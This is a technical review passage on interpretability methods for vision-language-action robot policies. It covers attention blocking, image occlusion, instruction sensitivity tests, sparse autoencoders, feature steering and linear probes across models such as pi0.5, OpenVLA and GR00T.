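In the Goal suite, only the instruction identifies the task, yet π0.5 succeeded in 96.5% of rollouts when its action tokens couldn't attend to any text. Success fell to 11.5% when image and text tokens couldn't attend to each other. The instruction must therefore have reached the actions through the image positions, as in the example of the red mug. These results suggest a different reading from that of Shi and colleagues, who conclude that π0.5 relies mainly on a route from vision to action, which limits the role of language.

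OpenVLA still completed 44.0% of the Spatial tasks when attention from action tokens to the image was blocked, so visual information must have taken the opposite route, reaching the action tokens through the text positions. The complete failure in the last row is therefore hard to interpret, because blocking the text removed the instruction, the fixed question and that visual information together.

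On the Long suite, blocking attention between image and text left π0.5 with no successes, but also stopping the action tokens from attending to the text raised success to 71.5%. Text positions cut off from the image probably hold unfamiliar vectors that disrupt the action expert when it reads them. Blocking results in general therefore need cautious interpretation, because a failure can come from damaged activations as well as missing information.

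With both blocks in place, the instruction cannot influence the actions. The 10.5% success rate on Goal is about what a policy would score if it always performed the same one of the ten tasks.

Shi and colleagues also blocked attention in parts of the network. On Long, preventing π0.5's action tokens from attending to the image reduced success to 4% at the most vulnerable point, while blocking their attention to the text there had little effect. OpenVLA was vulnerable across a wider range of layers.

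### Attention that drifts to the background

*GuidedVLA* (Jia, Yang and colleagues, RSS 2026) found that π0's action tokens often attend to irrelevant background. Only 8.1% of their attention fell on the task's objects, and the image patch with the most attention lay on one of those objects 2.2% of the time.

Jia and colleagues trained some attention heads to look at the objects. If P(k) is an action token's attention to position k and M(k) marks the positions that show the relevant object, the extra loss is

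loss = −log( sum over k of P(k) · M(k) )

The loss is zero when all the attention falls on the object. The guided heads run in a branch beside π0's original attention. Their output passes through a matrix initialised to zero before it is added, so training begins from π0's normal behaviour. Two further groups of heads learn to recognise the current stage of the task and to read depth features.

Attention to the objects rose to 84.0%, which mainly confirms that the extra loss worked. The gains in task success are more informative. Average success on LIBERO-Plus rose from 68.2% to 73.4% with the object heads and to 75.4% with all three groups. Across six tasks on two real robots, success with distracting objects present rose from 44.2% to 67.5%. Jia and colleagues also varied the share of guided attention that fell on the objects. As that share increased from a quarter to all of it, success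 with altered layouts rose from 61.3% to 74.6%.

This is good evidence that attention to objects can help, but weaker evidence that background attention caused π0's failures, because the depth heads alone also raised the LIBERO-Plus average, to 71.7%. Guidance also did not help with reworded instructions, where success went from 63.1% to 62.6%.

Figures for "relevant" attention also depend on what counts as relevant. Shi and colleagues found that 63% of π0.5's attention to the image fell on the robot and the task's objects combined. Judging such a figure requires knowing what share of the image those regions cover, because evenly spread attention would produce that same percentage.

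### Hiding parts of the image

Changing an input requires no access to activations, so the same test works on all six types of VLA. Shi and colleagues covered parts of the camera images and let the models act. On the Object suite, they painted over the target with the background colour.

| Model | Success with normal images | Success with the target hidden |
|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 70.0% | 0.3% |
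| π0.5 | 95.6% | 13.0% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 99.8% | 57.0% |
| X-VLA | 98.6% | 94.2% |

X-VLA hardly needed to see the object it was picking up. It may have inferred the position from the rest of the scene, or the paint covering the object may have left usable traces such as shadows. Success alone can't distinguish these explanations or show which layers supplied the position. On the Long suite, however, hiding the targets reduced X-VLA's success from 96.0% to 46.4%.

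The colour used to cover the gripper also affects the result. Covering it with the background colour lowered π0.5's score by an average of 52.9 percentage points over the four suites, while covering it in black lowered the score by only 6.7. A black patch hides the gripper's appearance but still shows where it is.

Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Embodied Interpretability*, an ICML paper, proposed a more systematic method, the Interventional Significance Score (ISS). For an input token i, it compares the policy's distribution over actions with and without that token:

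ISS(i) = average over recordings of the sum over t of KL( π(· | x(t)) ‖ π(· | x(t) with token i replaced) )

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how much two probability distributions differ. The replacement is an average image or text vector, which is less unusual than a vector of zeros. The inputs come from recordings, not rollouts.

Computing this for every token would take too long, so the implementation blurs random sets of image regions and measures the squared change in the predicted action a:

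score(r) = ( sum over masks k that blur region r of ‖a(k) − a‖² ) / ( N · (1 − p) )

N is the number of masks and p is the chance that a mask leaves a region untouched, so the denominator is the expected number of masks that blur r. Each mask also blurs other regions, but the effects of blurring those regions tend to average out over many masks.

The squared change can stand in for the divergence if the policy's actions follow a Gaussian distribution with a fixed spread σ, equal in every direction. If blurring moves the average action from μ to μ′, then

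KL = ‖μ − μ′‖² / (2σ²)

Flow-matching models can violate this condition because their actions can form two groups, for example when a robot can go around a cup on either side. Researchers would also need to use the same starting noise for the original and blurred images.

A second measure, the Nuisance Mass Ratio, is the fraction of the highest-scoring tokens that lie on parts of the scene with no physical role in the task, such as wall colour, reflections and distracting objects. *Embodied Interpretability* reports that policies with a higher ratio did worse in new environments, and that ISS gave more faithful explanations than existing methods. The ratio could therefore flag a fragile policy before anyone runs it on a robot, but someone has to decide which regions are irrelevant.

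### Empty, wrong and negated instructions

Grant and colleagues ran five VLAs with no instruction. Each cell gives the success rate with the correct instruction, then with an empty one.

| Model | Object | Goal | Spatial | Long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 100% → 96.0% | 98.0% → 12.0% | 92.0% → 58.0% | not given |
| GR00T N1.5 | 93.0% → 70.0% | 97.0% → 0% | not given | 83.0% → 67.0% |
| X-VLA | 100% → 60.0% | 94.0% → 10.0% | 98.0% → 48.0% | 87.6% → 28.0% |
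| π0.5 | 91.0% → 31.6% | 92.6% → 5.8% | 91.0% → 55.0% | 86.4% → 56.6% |
| SmolVLA | 89.2% → 0% | not given | not given | not given |

All four models tested on Goal needed the instruction. On Object, the scene is usually enough to identify the task, but the models differed greatly in how much they used it. Architecture alone doesn't explain this difference. SmolVLA and π0.5 are both layer-coupled expert models, and a SmolVLA fine-tuned on another benchmark, MetaWorld, succeeded in 82.0% of rollouts on that benchmark's easy tasks without an instruction and 85.0% with one.

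SmolVLA failed all 12 rollouts on Object when given empty, one-word or irrelevant prompts. This doesn't prove that it understands the words, because any unfamiliar prompt, even an empty one, might disrupt it. There is clearer evidence that π0.5 fails to understand, since it did the task in 96.7% of 30 rollouts when told not to. Yet probes could identify the type of prompt from the late layers of every model with over 99% accuracy.

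Li, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Paraphrase Consensus Is Not Self-Consistency*, avoided unfamiliar text by using the instruction for another task in the same suite. They still scored the robot on the original task and computed

language share = (success with correct instruction − success with wrong one) / success with correct instruction

OpenVLA-OFT's language share was 100% on Goal but 2% on Object, where it picked up the original object in 96% of rollouts even though the instruction named the wrong one. π0.5's share was 27% on Spatial, 67% on Object, 100% on Goal and 39% on Long. OpenVLA's was at least 97% on every suite, although it has the same language backbone as OpenVLA-OFT. The share is an upper limit on how much success requires the instruction, because a wrong instruction can also mislead a policy that could have succeeded without one.

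### When one phrase changes the result

A VLA's success can depend heavily on wording even when the meaning barely changes. *Rephrase Before You Act* (Watts and Cui, 2026) found that π0.5 turned on a stove in all 50 rollouts when told to "switch on the stove", but in only 2% when told to "switch on the hot plate". In another case, "fire up the stove" worked every time, while "turn on the stove" worked 6% of the time. Changing "Pepsi" to "pepsi" raised π0's success by 44 percentage points, which suggests that tokenization matters as well as word choice.

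Watts and Cui searched for these extremes, comparing 426 pairs of phrases on π0.5 without correcting for the number of comparisons. About 21 pairs would therefore look significant by chance, but chance can't explain a gap of 98 points.

π0.5's sensitivity was concentrated in tasks it had been fine-tuned on. There, 44% of the pairs differed significantly by at least 18 points, compared with 5% on other tasks. Deliberately convoluted instructions reduced success from 97% to 47% on the fine-tuned tasks, but only from 52% to 48% on the others.

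Li and colleagues measured the effect of more ordinary rewording. One paraphrase reduced OpenVLA's success on Spatial from 85.6% to 47.6%. For OpenVLA-OFT and π0.5, success fell clearly only on Goal, by 10.4 and 7.2 points respectively. One of the researchers judged that about a third of the paraphrases had changed the task, but excluding those didn't materially change the results.

### "Ignores language" and "sensitive to wording"

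Two robustness benchmarks made the claim that VLAs ignore language prominent. Fei, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *LIBERO-Plus*, varied seven aspects of each task, including the camera's viewpoint, the arm's starting pose, the lighting and the instruction. Modest changes to the viewpoint or pose reduced success from 95% to below 30%. The models seemed much less sensitive to language, and further tests led Fei and colleagues to conclude that they tended to ignore instructions completely. Jia and colleagues list results for several models:

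| Model | Camera viewpoint | Starting pose | Instruction | Object layout | All seven changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 0.8% | 3.5% | 23.0% | 28.5% | 15.6% |
| π0-FAST | 65.1% | 21.6% | 61.0% | 68.8% | 61.6% |
| π0 | 62.3% | 39.8% | 63.1% | 69.6% | 68.2% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 56.4% | 31.9% | 79.5% | 74.2% | 69.6% |

Newer models do better. *ΔWAM* (2026), which also learns to predict how the scene will change, averages 87.8%, and 91.2% with changed instructions.

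OpenVLA's and π0's success rates fell to zero when LIBERO-PRO shifted objects, which led Zhou and colleagues to attribute scores above 90% largely to memorisation. Later papers give conflicting accounts of LIBERO-PRO's results for reworded instructions. Watts and Cui say that paraphrases and even nonsense left success unchanged, while Li and colleagues say that success collapsed after minimal rewording.

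Much of the apparent conflict between findings that policies ignore language and findings that they are sensitive to it comes from combining results from different tasks and models. If a policy does at least as well with a paraphrase as with a wrong instruction, paraphrasing can lower its success rate by at most the gap between its success rates with the correct and wrong instructions. For OpenVLA-OFT, this gap is about two points on the Object suite and the entire success rate on the Goal suite, a difference that is lost when the two are averaged.

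A single policy can also show both behaviours on the same tasks. In Jiang and colleagues' tests on Object, replacing the instruction with a random sentence reduced π0.5's success from 98.2% to 64.9%, so the words affected its behaviour. But in the rollouts described earlier, π0.5 usually still went for the original object when the instruction named a different visible object. On a real robot, it picked up the original object in 74.2% of trials and the newly named one in 5.8%. Changing the instruction can therefore disrupt a familiar movement without directing the arm to a new target.

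The training data may explain this. Each LIBERO task has one fixed instruction, so a policy can learn to associate that exact string with a movement. Instructions in larger datasets may not vary much more. *LangGap* (2026) cites an audit that found fewer than 2% of instructions in VLA training data were linguistically unique.

Li and colleagues tested this explanation by training OpenVLA further on the same Spatial demonstrations with paraphrased instructions. Paraphrasing an instruction then raised the success rate by 2.0 points, within the margin of error, but lowered it by 32.0 points for a copy given the same extra training on the original instructions. The improvement carried over to phrasings neither copy had seen. The model trained on paraphrases succeeded with a wrong instruction 2.8% of the time, compared with 2.4% before the extra training, so it still depended on what the instruction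 asked for.

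## Sparse autoencoders on robot activations

Changing an instruction or covering an object shows what a policy depends on, but not how the network represents it. Researchers use sparse autoencoders (SAEs) to look for features that a person can name, such as "gripper above the target". The studies below cover every type of VLA except unified denoising models.

### Which vectors to train on

Grant and colleagues trained more than 520 SAEs on five VLAs. Swann, McGranahan and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Interpretable and Steerable Features in VLA Models*, studied π0.5 and OpenVLA. Xinchen Jin and colleagues at Purdue University studied the same two models in *Event-Grounded Sparse Autoencoders for Vision-Language-Action Policies*. The three groups chose different inputs for their SAEs.

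| Choice | Grant | Swann | Jin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layers | nearly all, in each stream | four in π0.5's backbone, four in its expert, five in OpenVLA | the same numbers for π0.5, four in OpenVLA |
| One training example | one token, or the average over the action tokens | the average over all tokens at a time step | one token |
| Features per activation dimension | 4 or 8 | 1 for π0.5, 0.5 for OpenVLA | 1 for π0.5, 8 for OpenVLA |
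| Active features per example | 64 | 64 or 100 | about 64 |

All three groups directly limit the number of active features instead of penalising feature activity. Grant and colleagues, for example, keep the 64 largest feature strengths and set the rest to zero. An extra loss term retrains dead features, which have stopped activating.

The second row of the table matters most. At each time step, π0.5's backbone processes 768 image tokens and a much smaller number of text tokens. Swann and colleagues average all the tokens in a time step, which covers one observation and one action, because they consider the time step the natural unit of robot behaviour. Averaging also saves space, because storing every token's activations from a single layer for 2,000 episodes would take about 3.5 terabytes. But image tokens dominate the average, so a feature that responds to one word is hard to find.

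Researchers recording from the action expert also have to choose a denoising step. Swann and colleagues recorded activations only at the last step, although they later steered the model at all ten. Jin and colleagues matched each action token to the moment the robot would execute its command, so the tenth token in a chunk is matched to a later moment than the first.

Once trained, an SAE can change the model in two ways:

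replacement: h ← ĥ

correction: h ← h + (a′ − a) · D

ĥ is the SAE's reconstruction of the activation h, a is its list of feature strengths, and D holds the feature directions. a′ is the same list after an edit, such as setting one feature to zero. Replacing h with ĥ discards whatever the SAE failed to reproduce, so it tests the SAE as a whole. Adding a correction to h keeps that part and changes only the edited features. If the researcher edits nothing, the correction is zero and the model behaves normally.

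### Accurate reconstructions that stop the robot

The usual measure of an SAE's accuracy is R², the share of the activations' variance that it reproduces. In Grant and colleagues' replacement experiment, described earlier, OpenVLA failed at every layer but the last despite an R² of 0.87 to 0.96, while OpenVLA-OFT kept 99.2% success. An R² of 0.96 leaves 4% of the variance unreproduced, so the error is typically 20% (√0.04) as large as the activation's deviation from its average.

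Jin and colleagues found the same contrast with even more accurate SAEs.

| Where the SAE's output replaced the activation | R² | Success without the SAE | Success with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, layer 0 | 0.911 | 68.0% | 0% |
| OpenVLA, layer 16 | 0.999 | 68.0% | 0% |
| OpenVLA, layer 24 | 0.998 | 68.0% | 0.2% |
| OpenVLA, layer 31 (last) | 0.995 | 68.0% | 34.8% |
| π0.5 backbone, four layers | 0.963 to 0.996 | 96.8% | 95.8% to 97.8% |
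| π0.5 action expert, four layers | 0.959 to 0.997 | 96.4% | 95.8% to 97.2% |

Both groups blame OpenVLA's discrete actions, where small errors can change which bin a token falls in and then compound. Suppose each token independently has probability p of landing in the wrong bin. A command has seven tokens, so a rollout of 160 commands has 1,120 tokens.

| p | All 7 tokens of a command unchanged | All 1,120 tokens of a rollout unchanged |
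|---|---|---|
| 1% | 93.2% | 0.001% |
| 0.1% | 99.3% | 32.6% |
| 0.01% | 99.9% | 89.4% |

With p at 1%, practically no rollout would match the original. Some would probably still succeed if the errors were random, because the neighbouring bin may differ by only a fraction of a millimetre and the policy has a chance to correct the error using the next image.

Jin and colleagues observed that in failed rollouts, OpenVLA's commands typically shrank to almost zero and stayed there, which suggests that the failures are systematic. Once the arm stops, the camera image stops changing, so the model receives the same input and produces the same near-zero command again.

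R² may also overstate the SAEs' accuracy. If one entry of the activation accounts for 99% of the variance, an SAE that reproduces only that entry has an R² of 0.99 and has lost everything else. At OpenVLA's layer 16, only 3.1% of the SAE's 32,768 features ever activated, which would fit this explanation. Measuring R² separately for each entry would test this explanation.

The 99.2% figure for OpenVLA-OFT is also favourable. Averaged over all 32 layers and four suites, replacement lowered its success from 95.4% to 80.1%, with the worst results after layer 20. Continuous actions therefore tolerate reconstruction errors much better than OpenVLA's tokens do, but the errors still reduce success. Grant and colleagues also varied the number of active features in two layers of π0.5's expert. Success was 45% with 32 active features and 85% with 128, about the same as without an SAE. An SAE with more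 active features is more faithful, but each of its descriptions is longer and harder to read.

### Averaging over the action tokens

Grant and colleagues then compared SAEs trained on single tokens with SAEs trained on the average over the action tokens. For the latter, they copied the reconstructed average to every position.

| Model | No SAE | One vector per token | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5, expert | 89.9% | 81.3% | 3.3% |
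| OpenVLA-OFT | 95.4% | 80.1% | 7.3% |
| X-VLA | 95.2% | 50.6% | 80.4% |
| GR00T N1.5, action transformer | 83.9% | 80.0% | 82.6% |
| SmolVLA, expert | 67.3% | 67.2% | 66.4% |

They conclude that the right choice depends on the architecture. If they are right, the action tokens in π0.5 and OpenVLA-OFT carry information specific to their position, such as whether the arm is approaching an object or already holding it, while those in the other three models are nearly interchangeable.

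Even a perfect SAE would fail this test on π0.5, though. If all 50 action positions hold the same vector after the last layer, the model predicts the same velocity for each of them. The starting noise ε differs between positions, so for any two commands i and j in the finished chunk:

a(i) − a(j) = ε(i) − ε(j)

The commands then differ from each other only by random noise. In OpenVLA-OFT, which has no noise, all eight commands in the chunk would be identical. The collapse shows that these models need different vectors at different positions, but it is only weak evidence about whether the SAE found useful features.

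Grant and colleagues also tried writing the average back as a correction. They describe this as adding the SAE's edit to the original activations. With m as the average over positions and m̂ as its reconstruction, a formula that fits their description is

h(i) ← h(i) + (m̂ − m)

The correction preserves the differences between positions. In single tests, it raised success from 0% to 73.3% on OpenVLA-OFT, from 2.0% to 82.0% on GR00T and from 3.3% to 100% on X-VLA, so at least part of the collapse came from the procedure. The correction was not tried on π0.5.

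These tests also cast doubt on the table. With replacement, X-VLA and GR00T scored 3.3% and 2.0%, yet the table gives them 80.4% and 82.6%. Perhaps the single tests used unusually sensitive layers. But the paper's descriptions of the procedure also conflict. According to the introduction, X-VLA and GR00T tolerate averaging as long as the reconstruction is applied as a correction, while according to a later section, all the averaged results used replacement. If the introduction is right, the table's results for the five models come from two different procedures.

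SmolVLA's tolerance for averaging is simpler to explain, because the hooks replaced only its feed-forward output and the rest of the residual stream still distinguished the positions. It therefore can't be compared with π0.5's.

The same caution applies to π0.5's backbone. Averaged SAEs gave 0% success at layers 0 to 12 but 60% to 85% at layers 14 to 17. Grant and colleagues suggest that late backbone activations vary little by position. However, the action expert reads the backbone at every layer, so a change at layer 14 leaves most of what it reads intact. It never reads the output of layer 17, so changing that output cannot affect the robot.

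Whether averaging is safe also depends on what information a researcher wants to keep. Grant and colleagues removed the instruction and tried to restore the goal by adding the activation difference that the instruction normally makes. On X-VLA, this worked in 50 of 90 rollouts. It worked in 54 when they first passed the difference through a per-token SAE, and in two when they used an averaged one. On GR00T's backbone, the three methods succeeded 93, 88 and 10 times out of 100, in the same order. An average can't preserve an instruction that the model stores differently at each word. *Action Atlas*, their public collection of SAEs, has the per-token versions as its main release for X-VLA, even though the averaged ones preserved more task success.

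A third kind of SAE did worse than the per-token version on every model. It adds a loss that makes features at neighbouring time steps more similar, an idea from language models, where neighbouring words often share a topic. On π0.5, the cosine similarity between neighbouring steps' features rose from 0.86 to 0.997, and the success rate fell to 71.5%. Robot control often depends on the change from one moment to the next, for example when the gripper has to close.

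### Memorised and general features

Swann and colleagues used averaged SAEs to ask whether a VLA learns reusable skills or individual demonstrations. They call a feature general if it responds to the same kind of event across many episodes, and memorised if it is tied to one episode, scene or narrow task. Four statistics describe each feature:

- coverage c, the share of episodes in which it activates at all
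- onsets o, how many times it switches on in those episodes, on average
- peak p, its average highest activation in them
- run length r, the average length of an active stretch as a share of the episode

They labelled 15 general and 15 memorised features by hand and fitted a formula to them. For LIBERO it is

P(general) = σ(−4.20 + 1.89·o + 1.80·c + 0.52·p − 0.36·r)

where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)). A second formula, for the real-robot dataset DROID, puts more weight on coverage:

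P(general) = σ(−1.78 + 0.74·o + 2.36·c + 0.35·p − 1.04·r)

| Model and data | Features | General | Memorised |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 backbone, LIBERO (40 tasks) | 7,175 | 188 | 97.4% |
| π0.5 backbone, DROID (1,545 tasks) | 6,649 | 719 | 89.2% |
| OpenVLA, LIBERO Goal (10 tasks) | 9,389 | 42 | 99.6% |

Swann and colleagues see a clear pattern in which larger and more varied data produces more general features. That is plausible, but some of the difference comes from using a different formula for each dataset. One LIBERO feature, F1939, activates once at the start of 73% of episodes and seems to represent the arm's resting pose. Its statistics are o = 1.00, c = 0.732, p = 0.037 and r = 0.127. The LIBERO formula gives it a 27% chance of being general, so it counts as memorised. With the same statistics, the DROID formula gives 64%.

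Under the LIBERO formula, a feature that switches on once per episode can hardly ever count as general. Even with full coverage, such a feature would need an average peak of about 1, far above F1939's 0.037. Swann and colleagues acknowledge that they probably undercount general features for this reason. Applying both formulas to both datasets would show how much of the gap remains.

The OpenVLA row is harder to interpret because the checkpoint named in the paper was fine-tuned on the Spatial suite, but the activations come from the Goal suite. The π0.5 totals also include backbone layer 17, whose output the action expert never receives.

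Swann and colleagues also compared training methods, using the same DROID formula throughout so that the scores were on one scale. The median feature's chance of being general was between 0.179 and 0.190 after ordinary fine-tuning and 0.206 with knowledge insulation. They treat this small difference as weak evidence. *Beyond Task Success* (2026) has since used the four statistics, along with three others, to compare VLAs with models that also predict future images.

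Some general features have convincing labels. F128 activates when the gripper is above an object it is about to grasp, and F1902 activates while the arm carries an object to its destination. To test these labels, Swann and colleagues added each feature's direction to every backbone token from the tenth time step on. With F128 added, the robot approached the object and hovered above it without picking it up. With F1902 added, the robot went straight to the destination without grasping the object, once pushing a basket out of the way.

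Both results match the labels, and a random disturbance would be unlikely to produce either. But Swann and colleagues tried each feature on only three tasks and give no success rates. They also report that many features with clear labels had little or unpredictable effect when steered. The first version of their paper included no tests on a physical robot, but according to Grant and colleagues, a later version uses SAE features to steer which object a real arm chooses when it has no instruction.

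### Features tied to events

Swann and colleagues labeled each feature by watching video alongside its activity, which takes time and can lead the viewer to see patterns that aren't there. Jin and colleagues start from the robot's movement. An algorithm reduces the gripper's path to the fewest points that stay close to the original when joined by straight lines. These points tend to fall at events such as reaching an object or letting go of it. A second algorithm groups similar points within each task by camera image, gripper state and progress, and keeps groups that occur in at least half the rollouts.

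They then score every feature by how its activity changes around such an event at time t:

score = max(0, sum over δ from −5 to 5 of q(δ) · z(t + δ))

Here z is the feature's activation and q is a template shaped like a brief pulse, a step up or a step down. Each template averages to zero, so a feature with constant activation scores zero. A feature that switches on as the gripper closes matches the step up. The events come from the gripper's path alone, so the SAE can't influence which moments count. The method misses anything that doesn't change the path, such as an object slipping.

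Jin and colleagues tested the scores by setting one feature at a time to zero, using a correction. They compared the features with the highest event scores, those with the highest average activation over the task, and random features.

| Where | No removal | Event-related | Most active | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, layer 31 | 68.0% | 48.8% | 63.5% | 68.7% |
| π0.5 backbone, four layers | about 97% | 94.2% to 96.0% | 94.0% to 96.7% | 95.8% to 96.3% |
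| π0.5 expert, layer 0 | 96.4% | 0% | 0% | 95.7% |
| π0.5 expert, layer 5 | 96.4% | 0.8% | 0.2% | 73.0% |
| π0.5 expert, layer 11 | 96.4% | 0% | 0% | 88.3% |
| π0.5 expert, layer 17 | 96.4% | 15.2% | 0% | 89.3% |

In OpenVLA, the features ranked highest by event score mattered more than those ranked highest by activation, and the two rankings shared only 5% of their top features. Removing the top three features by event score caused nearly all of the drop in performance. But removing a feature chosen for one task hurt another task about as much, so the features probably represent movements that many tasks share.

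Removing almost any highly ranked feature in π0.5's expert stops the robot. The SAE's size could explain this, so the features do not necessarily represent crucial concepts.

At layer 5, only about 152 of the autoencoder's 1,024 features activate, and about 64 of those are active at any moment. The most active ones may be on nearly all the time, so setting one to zero would remove a large, constant part of the activation and leave a vector unlike any the expert normally receives. Jin and colleagues likewise interpret the result as evidence of general sensitivity rather than event-specific features. Setting each feature to its average value instead of zero would be a gentler test.

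Removing a single feature from the backbone had little effect. Removing 16 random active features at layer 0 cut success on the Goal suite from 97.8% to 8.0%, but doing so at layer 16 had almost no effect. An early change affects more of the backbone layers that the expert reads, so this pattern may reflect how the backbone and expert are connected more than the features themselves.

Some edits changed the movement without causing failures. When Jin and colleagues multiplied one expert feature by 1.5, the robot lifted a bowl 6.1 centimetres higher than usual and still succeeded in all 30 trials. Editing another feature raised the lift by 7.2 centimetres on a different task, and the robot succeeded in all 20 trials. The first feature came from the random sample, so the event scores hadn't identified it.

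For the physical test, Jin and colleagues fine-tuned π0.5 to move a Mobile ALOHA arm towards red or yellow chips, depending on the instruction. Suppressing selected features in the action expert's last layer left the arm further from the correct chips, while the effects in earlier layers were noisier. The features therefore influence whether the arm follows the instruction, but the researchers couldn't reliably use them to choose which colour it moved towards.

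### An SAE trained on text

Reusing an SAE from a language model would save much of the work of training one on robot data. In the NeurIPS 2025 workshop paper *Controlling Vision–Language–Action Policies through Sparse Latent Directions*, Khan, Boskov and colleagues steered the discrete actions of a model similar to Magma, a VLA with a LLaMA language backbone. According to Grant and colleagues, the SAE was trained on text, and the steering controlled the gripper, in simulation only.

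The method compares pairs of inputs that require different actions, finds the SAE features that differ between them, and uses those features to form the steering direction. Swann and colleagues point out that this direction can combine many features, and that the paper doesn't examine whether the individual features are interpretable. A text-trained SAE can therefore be useful for steering even if its text labels no longer apply.

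Reusing a text SAE is most likely to work in a token-by-token model, because its actions come from the same stream and output matrix as words. The vectors in π0.5's action expert have a different width from the language model's, so a text SAE can't be applied to them directly. Even when the widths match, an SAE may not transfer. Grant and colleagues trained SAEs on X-VLA's activations in LIBERO, then applied them to the same model's activations when it controlled a different simulated arm, the WidowX. R² fell from 0.99 to 0.34 at the first layer, and by the middle of the network it was zero or below, no better than guessing the average. It is therefore worth measuring a text SAE's R² on robot activations before relying on its features.

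### What a feature label is worth

Grant and colleagues linked features to 79 concepts, such as "put", "open" and "bowl". For each feature, they computed how much more active it is in tasks that involve a concept than in tasks that don't, then multiplied this by how often the feature is active. On the Long suite, the top feature for each concept they list perfectly separates tasks that involve the concept from tasks that don't.

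This test is weak because it uses only ten tasks. "Open" applies to two of them and "interact" to only one. A feature that responds to the kitchen scene in that one task would pass as an "interact" feature with 100% accuracy.

Removing features is a stronger test, and many labelled features fail it. The table shows how often removing a single feature did not change success on a task.

| Model | Removals with no effect | Success without removal |
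|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 92% | 95.4% |
| X-VLA | 82% | 95.2% |
| GR00T N1.5 | 59% | 83.9% |
| π0.5 | 54% | 89.9% |
| SmolVLA | 28% | 67.3% |

Grant and colleagues think several features carry the same concept, so the others compensate when one is removed. That may be true, but the differences between models could partly be noise. Suppose removing a feature has no effect, and a researcher compares five rollouts with the removal to five without it. A policy that succeeds 99% of the time would get the same score in both sets 91% of the time, while one that succeeds 67% of the time would do so only 26% of the time because its results vary more. SmolVLA's low figure therefore doesn't show that its features matter more. Repeating the unmodified rollouts would measure how often scores match by chance.

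Noise can't explain the largest effects. In most layers of π0.5's expert and GR00T's action transformer, at least 40% of feature removals cut success by 50 percentage points or more. In the other three models, fewer than 10% of removals had effects that large in almost every layer. But even when removing a feature stops the robot, that doesn't confirm the feature's label, because removing a "bowl" feature would give the same result as removing a feature needed for any movement.

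One comparison in π0.5 suggests that features can affect task success without representing a clear concept. On the Object suite, success stayed at 93% when features chosen for their concepts were removed, but removing features chosen because they track the robot's commands lowered it by 14 points.

A convincing test of a feature's label would check for a specific, predicted change when the feature is removed. Removing a "bowl" feature should lower performance on tasks with bowls and leave other tasks unaffected. Timing can also help, since removing a "place" feature should matter late in a rollout. In GR00T, removing features only early in a rollout lowered performance by 29.7 points, nearly as much as removing them throughout (30.5), while removing them only late lowered it by 13.6. Grant and colleagues pooled these figures over many features, but the same comparison could test a single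 label.

Amplifying a feature can reveal an effect that removing it would miss, because the features that compensate for a missing one may not cancel an exaggerated one. *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* (2026) amplifies features by fixing their activation at a large value while the model runs. F128's label is among the better supported so far, because amplifying the feature made the robot hover, which matches the label. Most of the other labels describe when a feature is active, but nobody has shown that the robot uses the feature for the labeled purpose.

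## Linear probes and steering

Researchers have to interpret the features that a sparse autoencoder finds, but with a linear probe they start from a known quantity, such as the gripper's height. Probing needs only activations and labels, so it suits every type of VLA, although in models with an action expert researchers still have to choose a stream, a layer and a denoising step.

| Type and system | What the probe predicts | Result |
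|---|---|---|
| Token-by-token (OpenVLA, π0-FAST) and layer-coupled expert (π0, π0.5) | gripper position | R² of 0.81 to 1.00 |
| Layer-coupled expert: π0.5 | kind of prompt | 99.3% correct |
| Parallel regression: OpenVLA-OFT | which task the robot is doing | 97.7% to 100% correct |
| Separate action transformer: GR00T N1.5 | which task the robot is doing | 100% correct |
| Encoder-fed: X-VLA | kind of prompt | over 99% correct |

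The first row comes from Buurmeijer and colleagues, and the others from Grant and colleagues. R² is the share of the variance the probe predicts. The task results are less impressive than they look because in most LIBERO suites the image alone identifies the task.

### What high accuracy leaves open

π0.5 usually carried out a task even when told not to, yet a probe could identify the kind of prompt almost perfectly. These two results are compatible. Grant and colleagues' prompts included empty ones, negated ones ("don't pick up…") and general commands such as "move slowly", so a probe could tell them apart by a single word. Its accuracy shows that the words leave a trace in the activations. The model may still not represent what "don't" means, and its actions may not depend on that trace.

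Removing the direction that a probe reads is a stronger test. Grant and colleagues trained probes that predicted the robot's commands with an R² of 0.97 to 0.98. When they projected those directions out of the activations, rollouts failed. But many other edits also make rollouts fail, so failure alone is weak evidence that the model relies on those directions in particular. Removing the same number of random directions would show whether the probes' directions matter more than others.

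### Robot state and actions

Buurmeijer and colleagues averaged the backbone's token vectors at each layer and trained a separate probe for each quantity. In all four models, the probes predicted the robot's current state more accurately than its next command. R² for the gripper's orientation ranged from 0.53 to 0.99, and the probes predicted whether the gripper was open almost perfectly. Scores for commands were about a third lower on DROID than on LIBERO, while scores for the state hardly differed.

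These results suggest that policies trained on LIBERO learn a fairly rigid link between state and movement. Noisier labels could also explain the results, since people operating real robots don't always make the same movement in the same situation. Using the model's own command as the label, instead of the recorded one, would help distinguish the two explanations.

An earlier workshop abstract by Buurmeijer and colleagues described action information as poorly linearly separable in OpenVLA but accurately recoverable in π0.5. The revised paper no longer makes this contrast, and reports a larger gap between simulated and real data than between any two architectures. OpenVLA's data came only from real robots, and the model received one image and no joint measurements, so its lower scores can't be attributed to its discrete action tokens.

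### Predicting what happens next

*Emergent World Representations in OpenVLA* tested whether the model anticipates changes in the scene. Let e(t) be the average embedding of the image at time t. The probes used activations from layers 7, 15, 22 and 30 to predict

Δe = e(t + K) − e(t), for K = 1, 3, 10 and 30 steps

The data covered 400 LIBERO episodes. Probes on activations beat probes on embeddings at every K and in every suite, which the paper presents as evidence of an internal world model. However, the comparison favours the activations, because their probes could use whichever input worked better, activations alone or activations combined with embeddings.

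There is also a simpler explanation for why a probe can predict a later image. OpenVLA's activations contain information about the movement it is about to make, so the probe can learn that a leftward movement is followed by an image with the arm further left. It can learn this even if the model does not represent what any other movement would do.

Jeong, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis for Vision-Language-Action Models*, tested movements that the policy hadn't chosen. They paused OpenVLA-OFT at 404 moments in a LIBERO task with two mugs and executed 32 different action chunks from each. Their probe combines the last layer's compressed activations z with a list S of numbers that summarise the chunk's path:

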